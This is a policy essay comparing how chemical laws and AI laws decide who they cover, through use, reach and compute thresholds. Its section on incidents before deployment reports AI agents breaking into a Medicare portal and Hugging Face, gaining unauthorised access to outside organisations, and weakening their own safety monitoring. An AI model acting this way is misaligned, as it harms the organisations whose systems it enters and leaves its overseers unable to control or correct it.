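In June 2020 EPA judged 53 uses of the solvent separately and found that 47 presented an unreasonable risk to health and six did not (Bergeson 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*). In 2022, under a new administration, EPA replaced these findings with a single finding that the substance as a whole presented an unreasonable risk. In May 2024 it made single findings its general procedure (EPA 2024, *Procedures for Chemical Risk Evaluation Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*). According to AIHA (2024), an association of workplace health specialists, the agency would also no longer assume that workers always wear protective equipment.

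Five days after that procedure appeared, EPA published its rule on methylene chloride. The rule banned 40 of the 53 uses and allowed the other 13 under strict controls, so it regulated even the six uses that EPA had cleared in 2020.

Supporters of the single finding argue that exposures add up. If a person receives 60% of the tolerable dose at work and another 60% from a product at home, each use looks safe on its own, but the total is 20% over the limit. They also note that the statute refers to the risk of "a chemical substance". Opponents reply that the same sentence refers to the conditions of use, and that one unsafe use shouldn't count against the others. *EPA's Proposed Course Corrections to TSCA Risk Evaluation Procedures*, a law firm's note, reports that EPA itself later raised a version of this objection, arguing that after a finding against the whole substance, every use must go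 forward to regulation, including those the agency had found safe. Industry groups also have an interest in separate findings, because a finding that a use is safe can block state restrictions on it.

Adding up exposures makes sense, but it doesn't require a single finding. EPA could judge each use separately and still count people's exposure from other sources.

EPA began to retreat in May 2025, when it told the court hearing the challenge to the methylene chloride rule that it would no longer defend two of its positions, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent* (2025). In September it proposed returning to separate findings. The proposal would also let EPA leave some uses and exposures out of an evaluation. *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (Hatcher, Lee and Kendrick, 2026) describes it as the third version of the procedure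 since 2016. EPA planned to publish the final version in April 2026. An article in the National Law Review treats the 2024 procedure as the current regulation and says only that the final replacement is expected in 2026.

On 15 September 2026, the Fifth Circuit held that TSCA requires a judgement on each condition of use, and it struck down both EPA's methylene chloride rule and the finding behind it (Jones, 2026, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*). The court also found too little evidence for EPA's assumption that workers wear no protective equipment. That assumption mattered because the rule had set an eight-hour exposure limit of 2 parts per million, while OSHA's limit is 25. EPA must now reconsider, and the rule's bans and limits no longer apply.

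The ruling does not mean that the solvent is safe, and other appeals courts may read the statute differently. In August 2026 several states were still defending a whole-substance approach in another court, in a case about the solvent trichloroethylene. Whichever reading prevails, EPA will need better evidence about how people use a chemical. Bergeson (2026) stresses in *The East Fork Decision* that TSCA demands "substantial evidence", a stricter standard than most federal agencies face, and that EPA can't dismiss information in its record without a robust justification.

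### Purpose in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention relies on purpose more than any of these laws does. Its general purpose criterion treats every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. A hospital may treat cancer with a few grams of nitrogen mustard, a close chemical relative of mustard gas, but it could not justify a stock of several tonnes. The criterion treats quantity as evidence of intent and sets no fixed limit.

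The criterion covers substances that are not on the treaty's schedules. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent that was not yet scheduled. The member states added such agents to the schedules in 2019, but using one as a weapon was already illegal. Chlorine is also unscheduled. In January 2023 investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty, found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian government forces had dropped chlorine cylinders on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people.

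But inspectors cannot see intent, and they cannot visit every factory that holds a toxic chemical. The treaty therefore also lists chemicals in schedules and sets amounts above which member states must declare what their companies do with them.

| Group | Example | Yearly amount that requires a declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons and close precursors with few other uses | Sarin | Almost any production; laboratories that make less than 100 grams for research or medicine are exempt |
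| Schedule 2: precursors and toxic chemicals with some commercial uses | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and for making mustard gas | 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical (1 tonne for thiodiglycol) |
| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry uses on a large scale | Phosgene, used to make plastics | 30 tonnes |
| Most other organic chemicals | Acetone | 200 tonnes per site, or 30 tonnes per plant if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine |

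Under the RMP, quantity determines who is covered, and their duties then depend on the setting. The treaty's ban applies to everyone and to any amount, and quantity determines only where inspectors look routinely. A factory that stays below 30 tonnes of phosgene does not have to declare it, but still may not put it in a shell.

### What regulators and suppliers cannot see

A rule based on use depends on good information about that use, which takes a long time to collect. EPA named methylene chloride as one of its first ten substances for evaluation in December 2016. It then took three and a half years to judge the chemical's 53 uses and almost four more to write the rule, which lasted 28 months. A threshold in pounds would not have distinguished a ventilated factory from a closed bathroom, but EPA could have written one much faster.

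Suppliers have less information than regulators and fewer powers to obtain it. Suppose a manufacturer sells a solvent to a distributor, which sells it to a paint maker, which sells the paint to a furniture workshop. The manufacturer has to describe safe conditions for a workshop whose name it doesn't know. The workshop may not explain its process, because it considers it a trade secret or has never heard of the manufacturer. So manufacturers tend to describe uses in standard categories, such as "industrial spraying", which can be too general for a worker to know which fan or gloves to use.

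More information is lost when companies mix substances. The paint maker may receive separate scenarios for a dozen ingredients, some with conflicting advice, and must combine them into one sheet that a small workshop can follow. If it includes everything, the sheet may run to more than a hundred pages and nobody will read it, but condensing the advice may remove the one condition that mattered to a customer with an unusual process.

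*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) finds a similar split in AI. The original developer can't foresee every modification of its model, and the firm modifying it may know too little about the original model. A chemical supplier's product at least has the same hazards for every customer, unless a customer mixes it or reacts it with something else.

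## AI duties triggered by how and where a system is used

An employer can use the same chatbot to plan the canteen menu and to choose which job applicants to interview. The training compute is the same for both uses, but only the second can keep someone from getting a job. Laws with use-context triggers regulate that second use, however small the model. A program that scores job applicants may therefore carry heavier duties than a frontier model that plans menus, even if the program could be trained on a laptop.

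### The EU's list of high-risk uses

The EU AI Act classifies some AI systems as high-risk because they belong to products, such as medical devices, that already need an outside safety check. For other systems, it relies on Annex III, which lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. The Commission can add uses by secondary legislation, but a harmful use that isn't listed stays outside the high-risk rules until the Commission adds it.

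The duties depend on the purpose the provider, usually the developer, intends for the system. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), authorities would look for that purpose in the provider's instructions, contracts, advertising and technical documents. The provider must classify the system before selling it, so a system can be high-risk before anybody has used it. Adding a human reviewer doesn't by itself change the classification, because the purpose stays the same.

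Similar software can be classified differently depending on who uses it. In examples from the European Commission, a program that matches CVs to vacancies is high-risk if an employment agency uses it to rank candidates, but is not on the high-risk list if candidates use it to rank vacancies for themselves.

Article 6(3) exempts systems that fall under a listed use but pose no significant risk. The European Commission's *Article 6* page gives four grounds for exemption: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a human has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepares for an assessment that someone else will make. The Commission's hiring examples show which systems it would exempt and which it would not.

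| Hiring tool | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks CVs and suggests the top five | High-risk | Recruiters rely mainly on the ranking |
| Aims job advertisements at particular users | High-risk | Affects who hears about the job |
| Checks a lawyer's bar number against the official register | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
| Schedules interviews | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
| Looks for bias in past decisions, using anonymised data | Exempt | Detects patterns after the decision |
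| Suggests changes to a candidate's own CV | Not a listed use | The candidate controls it |

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate something like their reliability or performance at work. Most tools that score individuals therefore do not qualify.

A provider might try to avoid these duties by splitting a CV-ranking system into separate modules for extracting qualifications, comparing them with the job and sorting the results. The European Commission would treat the modules as one system if together they materially influence the decision. Seveso III similarly applies to the total quantity of dangerous substances on an operator's site, even if they are divided between tanks.

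The provider itself decides whether its system qualifies for the exemption. It must write down its reasons, register the system in an EU database and show its assessment to the authorities on request. The authorities can reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amended the AI Act, keeps the registration duty but requires less detail.

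General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify because their providers market them for almost any use. Under the draft guidelines, a system that its provider presents as broadly applicable counts as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising shows the chatbot sorting CVs. The guidelines will not be binding, even in their final form. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance company, expected the final version by the end of the year.

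### Duties, roles and dates

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, use suitable training data, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can supervise it. Before selling the system, the provider must also check that it meets the Act's requirements. For most Annex III uses, the provider can carry out this check itself.

The deployer has fewer duties. An employer that buys a CV-ranking tool must follow the instructions, assign a competent person to supervise it, keep its logs for at least six months and tell workers and applicants about it. Public bodies, and companies that assess people for credit or for life and health insurance, must also examine a system's effects on fundamental rights before they start using it.

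A company that uses an AI system can take on the provider's duties by changing the system's intended purpose. For example, this happens if a company buys a writing assistant whose provider has clearly excluded use in hiring, and sets it up to rank job applicants. Similarly, under REACH, a customer that uses a solvent in a way its supplier doesn't support may have to write its own safety report.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, signed on 8 July 2026, delayed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the consolidated Act of 27 July 2026, which includes these amendments. Legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation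 of national authorities.

The new dates also work as thresholds. A system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, and once one unit has been lawfully sold, the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A provider that releases a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling it unchanged to private employers, while a rival that releases an identical tool in January 2028 must comply from the start, even though both tools pose the same risk to applicants. The exemption may not last long for software that needs frequent updates, but providers and authorities could easily disagree about which updates are significant.

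### Automated decisions in the United States and South Korea

Colorado passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The old act covered systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, "consequential decisions", such as whether somebody gets a job or a loan. The new act, SB 26-189, covers automated tools that "materially influence" such decisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new act applies from 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI developer xAI delays it.

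Colorado's replacement AI law changed the duties more than the trigger. The legislature dropped the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and, after mounting concern about overregulation, impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). The remaining duties are mainly transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review (Constangy, *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*). Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored the bill, told CBS News that the earlier law "was pretty aggressive".

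California's main rules, issued by its privacy agency, apply to companies that are large enough, or handle enough personal data, to fall under the state's privacy law. They cover the use of technology that processes personal information to replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in significant decisions about matters such as lending, housing, education, employment or healthcare. From January 2027, companies using technology this way must give people notice beforehand, explain the decision on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

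California's rules do not cover a tool if a human reviewer understands its output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. This review would not take the tool out of the EU's high-risk class. A company that meets California's conditions may well make better decisions. But a recruiter who gets through 400 ranked applications in an hour spends an average of nine seconds on each, and an inspector who sees only the company's written procedure might not notice.

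Illinois has a simpler trigger. Since January 2026, an employer that uses AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion or dismissal must tell the people affected that it does so and must not use AI in a way that has a discriminatory effect. The ban applies whether or not a human makes the final decision.

South Korea's AI Basic Act defines high-impact AI separately from its compute threshold. A system is high-impact if it operates in a listed field, such as healthcare, energy, transport, hiring or loan screening, and could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. Operators must check in advance whether their system qualifies and can ask the science ministry to confirm.

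| Law | Fact that starts the duties | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex III | The provider intends the system for a listed use | Risk management, documentation and human oversight |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | An automated tool materially influences a consequential decision | Notice, records and human review |
| California privacy rules | Technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in a significant decision | Notice, explanation and opt-out |
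| Illinois employment law | An employer uses AI in an employment decision | Notice, and no discriminatory effect |
| South Korea, high-impact AI | A system in a listed field could significantly affect life, safety or rights | Risk management, explanation, human oversight and records |

Whether these laws apply depends largely on words such as "materially" and "substantially". A company can weigh 2,500 pounds of chlorine, but it has to judge how much an AI system's score influenced a recruiter, and it has an interest in finding that the influence was small.

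### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies when an employer uses an automated tool to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. The employer must have the tool independently audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit, and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

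The audit's main figure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool passes 40% of male applicants and 28% of female applicants, the ratio for women is 0.28/0.40 = 0.7. The law sets no minimum ratio, but American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as possible evidence of discrimination. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.7 therefore gives potential plaintiffs a figure they could cite.

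The city's rules also make it fairly easy for an employer to fall outside the law. They cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If an employer gives an AI score a weight of 30%, an interview 35% and a recruiter's opinion 35%, the law doesn't apply, even though the score could still decide who gets the job.

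For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, as a job applicant would. They found 18 published audits and 13 notices. Because employers had almost complete discretion to decide whether the law covered them, the researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking it. An employer with no audit might not use such a tool, might consider its tool exempt, or might be ignoring the rules.

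The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) later suggested that some of the silence was non-compliance. It found that the city department in charge relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. Applicants are poorly placed to complain, since somebody who never received a notice may not know that a tool rejected them. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

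These findings are good evidence that a loosely worded use trigger lets companies leave a law's scope without telling anyone. They are weaker evidence that companies do this deliberately, because neither study shows that employers changed their hiring methods to stay outside the law. New York has no record of hiring tools comparable to the Massachusetts data on chemical use.

A provider that claims an exemption under Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act has to register publicly, so researchers could count the claims and authorities could check a sample. But a provider that decides its system has no listed high-risk use does not have to register.

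### Reach as a measure of exposure

Some laws base duties on how many people or businesses use a system. This number is a proxy for exposure, which training compute does not measure. Tonnage bands in the chemical law REACH serve a similar purpose.

The AI Act lets the Commission consider a general-purpose model's reach when deciding whether to designate the model as having systemic risk. The EU's Digital Services Act makes reach the main trigger for its strictest duties, which apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The Digital Omnibus connects the two laws by having the Commission supervise AI systems that are part of these services, citing their "reach, impact and potential to cause complex and large societal harms".

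Reach works best as a trigger for harms that add up. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation out of every million. A service with 100 million conversations a day would give about 100 dangerous answers daily, while one with 50,000 would give one every 20 days. The model is equally faulty in both services, but the case for making the larger one pay for an outside audit is much stronger.

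The number of users is a much weaker indicator of risk for catastrophic misuse. A model with 40 users is very dangerous if one of them can use it to make a pathogen. A model in a test environment has no outside users but may still have internet access.

Counting users is also difficult. A software company that builds a model into its product may count as one business user while serving five million people, and nobody can count the copies of a model that people run on their own computers. User numbers can rise faster than regulators respond. By one widely quoted estimate, ChatGPT had 100 million users worldwide within about two months of its release in 2022. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish their user numbers only every six months, and its strictest duties begin four months after the Commission designates a service.

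### Incidents before deployment

Unlike a hiring tool, which cannot reject applicants until an employer uses it, a frontier model can do harm while its developer is still testing it or using it internally. This is especially true if the model works as an agent, carrying out long tasks with tools such as a web browser.

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June, one agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents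 disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that in two other cases, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring.

A list of intended uses would help little here, because no provider would describe breaking into a health portal as its system's purpose, and an agent can do it during a task that isn't on any list. If the developer runs the agent itself, there may also be no customer with a deployer's duties.

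The EU is now testing how far its law extends. Its AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about two incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In one, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, and in the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Formal investigations could open in December, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

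*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. The main obstacle to coverage is Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or goes into service. The exclusion does not apply to testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's servers are clearly a real-world setting. But the Act defines such testing as a trial outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data on a system's intended purpose, and an agent's escape from a simulation fits that definition poorly.

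The Commission has a better argument under the systemic-risk rules, because under its guidelines a developer may have to notify it of a model before training ends. That would make little sense if the exclusion covered everything before release. But guidelines cannot override the Act, which defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market. OpenAI is clearly the provider of the models it sells, but it may not yet be the provider of a model it is still testing. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

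Under the EU AI Act, a company puts an AI system into service when it first uses the system for its own purposes in the EU. A laboratory in San Francisco could therefore use its strongest system for its own research and programming for years without putting it into service in this sense.

California's frontier AI law directly addresses developers' internal use of their models. It requires large developers to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from that use. Its duty to report incidents is narrow. Loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and the other categories mostly require a similar harm or a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer could argue that it need not report a break-in that exposed health records but injured nobody.

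Chemical law also has lighter rules for research, but TSCA's research exemption requires qualified supervision and health warnings. The AI Act's exclusion for research and testing has no such conditions.

### Released weights and hidden purposes

A use trigger is hard to enforce if nobody can see the use. When customers reach a model through the developer's servers, the developer can notice that somebody is writing malware and close the account. Once the developer publishes the weights, people can run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot see what they do. An honest company that ranks job applicants with a downloaded model will still try to follow the high-risk rules, but a criminal gang that uses it to attack hospitals will not.

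People can hide their purpose even when a model runs on the developer's servers. Security professionals have good reasons to ask how to break into a network, and an attacker can send the same request. The attacker can also spread the work over several accounts so that each request looks harmless, much as groups of buyers divided their purchases of cold medicine. A ban on such use lets courts punish attackers after they are caught, but that is poor protection against an attack that could kill thousands.

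The Digital Omnibus added a ban to the AI Act, applicable since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban depends on purpose for deployers, but for providers it also covers systems never intended to produce such material if they foreseeably and reproducibly do so without significant technical modification and lack reasonable safeguards. A provider therefore can't avoid the ban merely by disclaiming the use. If users bypass the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, which limits what authorities can expect once people have downloaded the weights.

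This combination of capability and use works without a compute threshold because the harm is visible in the output. A tester can try to produce a banned image in a few minutes, but testing whether a model would give meaningful help with a biological weapon is much harder, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4.

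## Changing a threshold and leaving its reach

If lawmakers find after a few years that a threshold covers the wrong cases, someone has to change it and decide what happens to the sites or models it already covered. The chemical thresholds below changed after an accident or a change of government. The main AI thresholds have barely changed so far, but two laws and one federal bill already specify how to revise them.

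### Ammonium nitrate after Toulouse

On 21 September 2001, between 300 and 400 tonnes of ammonium nitrate exploded at the AZF fertiliser factory in Toulouse, France. The blast killed 31 people and injured about 2,500. The building where it happened held "off-specs", material that had failed the product specification. Off-specs can contain impurities or grains of the wrong size, which can make them easier to detonate than fertiliser that meets the specification.

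The Seveso II Directive, then in force, had two entries for ammonium nitrate, and legislators had written neither with rejects in mind. The lower-tier thresholds were 350 tonnes for purer grades and 1,250 tonnes for fertiliser, so a warehouse with 300 tonnes of rejects and nothing else was below both. In December 2003 the EU replaced the two entries with four. Rejects, listed as "off-specs", now had a lower-tier threshold of 10 tonnes and an upper-tier threshold of 50 tonnes, one-sixth of what the same warehouse held. Member states had until July 2005 to apply the change, nearly four years after the explosion.

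The Toulouse factory was already in the upper tier, so the new entries would not have changed its tier. They mattered for smaller stores of rejects elsewhere. An accident doesn't always lead to such a change. After the explosion at West, Texas, EPA decided to leave the RMP list unchanged.

Before a substance can be removed from Seveso III, the European Commission must assess whether it could cause a major accident under normal or reasonably foreseeable abnormal conditions, so a record without accidents is not enough. The Commission considers the substance's physical form, its properties and, where relevant, its packaging. A toxic compound that companies handle only as solid lumps might pass, because lumps don't drift off the site. Even then, the Commission can only propose the removal, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must pass it into law.

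The thresholds for a substance with no entry of its own can change more easily, because new tests may put it in a different hazard category.

### "Once in, always in"

A site can usually stop being subject to Seveso or the RMP by holding less of a substance. American regulators have disagreed for thirty years about whether factories should similarly be able to stop being subject to air pollution standards by emitting less.

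Under one section of the Clean Air Act, a factory is a major source of hazardous air pollutants, such as benzene and mercury, if it could emit at least 10 tons a year of any one of them or 25 tons combined. Major sources must meet strict standards based on what the best-performing plants achieve. Factories below the thresholds are "area sources". Illinois Lawyer Now's *EPA Returns to Prior Approach to Major Source Reclassification* (2026) explains that their standards can be based on more generally available technology or management practices.

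In 1995 EPA issued a memo that became known as "once in, always in". After the first compliance date for a standard, a major source had to keep meeting that standard even if its emissions later fell below the thresholds. According to the consultancy ALL4, the aim was to prevent "backsliding". Without this policy, a factory that installed equipment to cut its emissions of a solvent from 40 tons a year to 4 could leave the standard, spend less on maintenance, let its emissions rise to 9 tons and still count as an area source.

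The policy also weakened the incentive to do more than the standard required, because a factory that switched to a harmless solvent still had the obligations of a major source.

EPA withdrew the policy in a 2018 memo and changed its regulations two years later. EPA's *Reclassification of Major Sources as Area Sources Under Section 112* (2020) relies on the statute's plain language, which defines a major source by what it emits or could emit and sets no deadline for leaving the category.

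In a fact sheet, EPA (2020) estimated that 7,183 factories were subject to major-source standards. About a third of them (roughly 2,400) already emitted less than 75% of the threshold amounts. In its main scenario, EPA treated these as the factories that might leave, though it could not be certain which would apply to do so. It expected that most of those that left would not increase their emissions, partly because many would still need their controls to stay below the thresholds. But a factory that emits 7 tons of a pollutant could emit 40% more and remain an area source.

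In September 2024 EPA partly restored the old policy. Factories that emit any of seven pollutants that persist and build up in living things would have to keep meeting major-source standards even after reclassification. Open Legal Blog Archive's *EPA Issues Final Rule for Major Source Reclassification Under Clean Air Act* (2024) reports EPA's view that this would keep at least 90% of total emissions of the seven under national standards. Factories that emit only other pollutants could still leave the major-source standards by reclassifying.

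Congress repealed the 2024 rule on 20 June 2025, and EPA reinstated the 2020 rule on 2 January 2026, according to Harvard EELP's *Once In Always In Guidance for Major Sources*. Because Congress acted under the Congressional Review Act, EPA cannot issue a rule substantially similar to its 2024 compromise without new legislation.

A factory that falls below an emissions threshold by cutting its emissions from 40 tons to 4 has become cleaner. Nobody can reduce the compute already used to train an AI model, so a model usually falls below a compute threshold only when somebody raises the threshold. If the EU raised its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations, Llama 3.1 405B would fall below it, but the model would be unchanged and anybody could still download it.

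### Who may change the AI thresholds

| Threshold | Who may change it | Direction | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seveso III amounts | European Parliament and Council | Either | Cover substances that could cause a major accident |
| RMP amounts | EPA, by regulation | Either | Prevent death, injury and serious environmental harm from accidental releases |
| EU AI Act, 10^25 | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Either | Reflect the state of the art |
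| California's SB 53, 10^26 | State legislature, after a yearly recommendation | Either | Keep the definition on models at the frontier |
| FRONTIER Act, 10^26 (proposed) | An Under Secretary of Commerce | Up only | Cover models that present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest |

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. It lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. The Commission would use a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. Changing the AI threshold therefore takes much less political effort than changing a Seveso threshold.

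Maldonado contrasts this power with California's law, which requires only an annual reassessment. The department in charge can recommend a new threshold, but only the legislature can change it, by passing a bill. This gives elected politicians control over who is covered, but a good recommendation may have no effect.

The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill, would let the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and development spending. The Under Secretary would have to review them at least every two years, decide whether an increase was warranted and publish the reasons. An increase could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication and would apply only to later obligations, so a developer that had failed to report an incident under the old threshold would still be liable.

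### When the same ability needs less compute

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its aim. Suppose a threshold starts at 10^26 and frontier training runs keep growing fivefold a year. A threshold that tracks the frontier would have to rise to 2.5 × 10^27 in two years. But if the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold to tenfold a year, as the estimates in an earlier section suggest, a threshold that tracks a fixed ability would have to fall to between 10^24 and 1.1 × 10^25 over the same two years. The two thresholds would then differ by a factor of at least 225.

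The FRONTIER Act has the second aim but allows only the first kind of change, even though the Under Secretary would have to take algorithmic efficiency into account. Suppose the Under Secretary found in 2029 that models trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could give serious help with a biological weapon. The Under Secretary could not lower the compute threshold from 10^26 and would have to ask Congress to do it. The Secretary's emergency orders would not cover those models, because the orders also apply only above the threshold. The bill would also override any transparency or audit duties that states imposed to fill the gap.

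There are reasons to limit an official's power to lower a threshold. With such a limit, a start-up planning a training run just below 10^26 would know that no regulation could bring it under the Act halfway through. An ability can also become less dangerous as defences improve, for example if software companies repair the flaws that a model could exploit. Many supporters of compute thresholds also always expected them to rise. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says the 10^26 threshold should rise over time so that it affects only a small number of frontier systems.

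These arguments support strict conditions for lowering the threshold, such as published test results and a long notice period, more than they support a complete ban on lowering it. A power only to raise thresholds makes more sense for revenue and spending, because inflation gradually pushes smaller companies above a fixed dollar amount. The 180-day delay also suits this power poorly. Advance notice helps developers prepare for new duties, but raising a threshold can only remove duties, so the delay would mainly postpone relief.

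### How many models are above the thresholds

When President Biden set the 10^26 threshold in 2023, no model on the market had crossed it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, as the first in its data to do so.

In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 publicly known models trained with at least 10^25 operations. Two have estimates above 10^26: Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI calls the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative and gives a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so the model may be on either side of the 10^26 threshold.

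Epoch AI rates only nine of the list's 33 entries as high-precision. When a developer had not published enough information, Epoch AI often inferred a language model's compute from its benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. It could not rule out that another 22 models were above 10^25. The number has certainly grown since then, because developers were announcing about two models a month above 10^25 in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*.

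To forecast these counts, Epoch AI projected the size of the largest training run from spending, chip performance and training time. It then distributed the other models below this maximum in roughly the proportions seen since 2010. Its median forecast is 10 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The 2030 figure ranges from 61 if investment stalls to 528 if it booms.

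In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning instead started from the total computation available for AI, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year. They assigned 30% to 40% of it to training models for release and, based on past patterns, gave about 90% of that share to models with at least a tenth of the compute of the year's largest. Their median forecast is 24 models above 10^26 by the end of 2026, close to Epoch AI's 30, and 47 by the end of 2027, well below Epoch AI's 80.

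Kumar and Manning also checked their method against the actual counts for 2020 to 2023, and all of them fell within its 90% intervals. This was an easy test, because they had fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023.

Both forecasts only approximate the number of models that a law would cover. They rely on a database of notable models, which misses many that are far below the frontier. Epoch AI also counts a base model and its later variants as one model, while a regulator might count them separately. On the other hand, some of the forecast models will never be available in the EU or the United States. The rising trend appears in every scenario, so it is much more reliable than any single number.

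### Thresholds relative to the largest training run

A relative threshold rises automatically as the largest training runs grow. Suppose a law covers any new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. If that run took 4 × 10^26 operations, the threshold is 4 × 10^25, and the law covers a new model trained with 6 × 10^25. A year later, another company completes a run of 2 × 10^27. The threshold rises to 2 × 10^26, and the law no longer covers new models trained with 6 × 10^25.

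Kumar and Manning forecast how many models each kind of threshold would cover. The table gives their medians.

| Year | Above 10^25, total at year end | Above 10^26, total at year end | New models that year with at least a tenth of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 | 16 |
| 2028 | 165 | 81 | 15 |

The two middle columns include models from earlier years and the last does not, which exaggerates the contrast. Roughly 34 new models would exceed the fixed 10^26 threshold in 2028, compared with 15 for the relative threshold. The figures for the relative threshold are also uncertain, with a 90% interval of 7 to 35 for 2028. Still, a regulator could plan its staffing around a number that stays near 15.

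*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which borrows ideas from banking regulation, adds that developers would find it harder to time their releases around a moving threshold. The same uncertainty would also affect developers who aren't trying to avoid the law, because the threshold would depend on the size of a competitor's training run.

A threshold set at one-tenth of the largest training run could move abruptly. Before Grok-3, the largest run for which Epoch AI had a numerical estimate was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold would have been 5 × 10^24. Grok-3 would have raised it to 4.6 × 10^25. A new model trained with as much compute as GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 405B, each at about 3.8 × 10^25, would have been far above the threshold before Grok-3 and below it afterward.

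Kumar and Manning suggest that a regulator could fix the threshold for three months at a time, based on the largest model at the start of each period. Developers would then at least know the threshold when they began a short training run. The regulator would also need confidential figures from developers, since even the estimates that Epoch AI labels "confident" are accurate only to within a factor of three. Another option is to cover a fixed number of models. Epoch AI does this in its database, defining a "frontier model" as one that was in the top five by training compute at its release.

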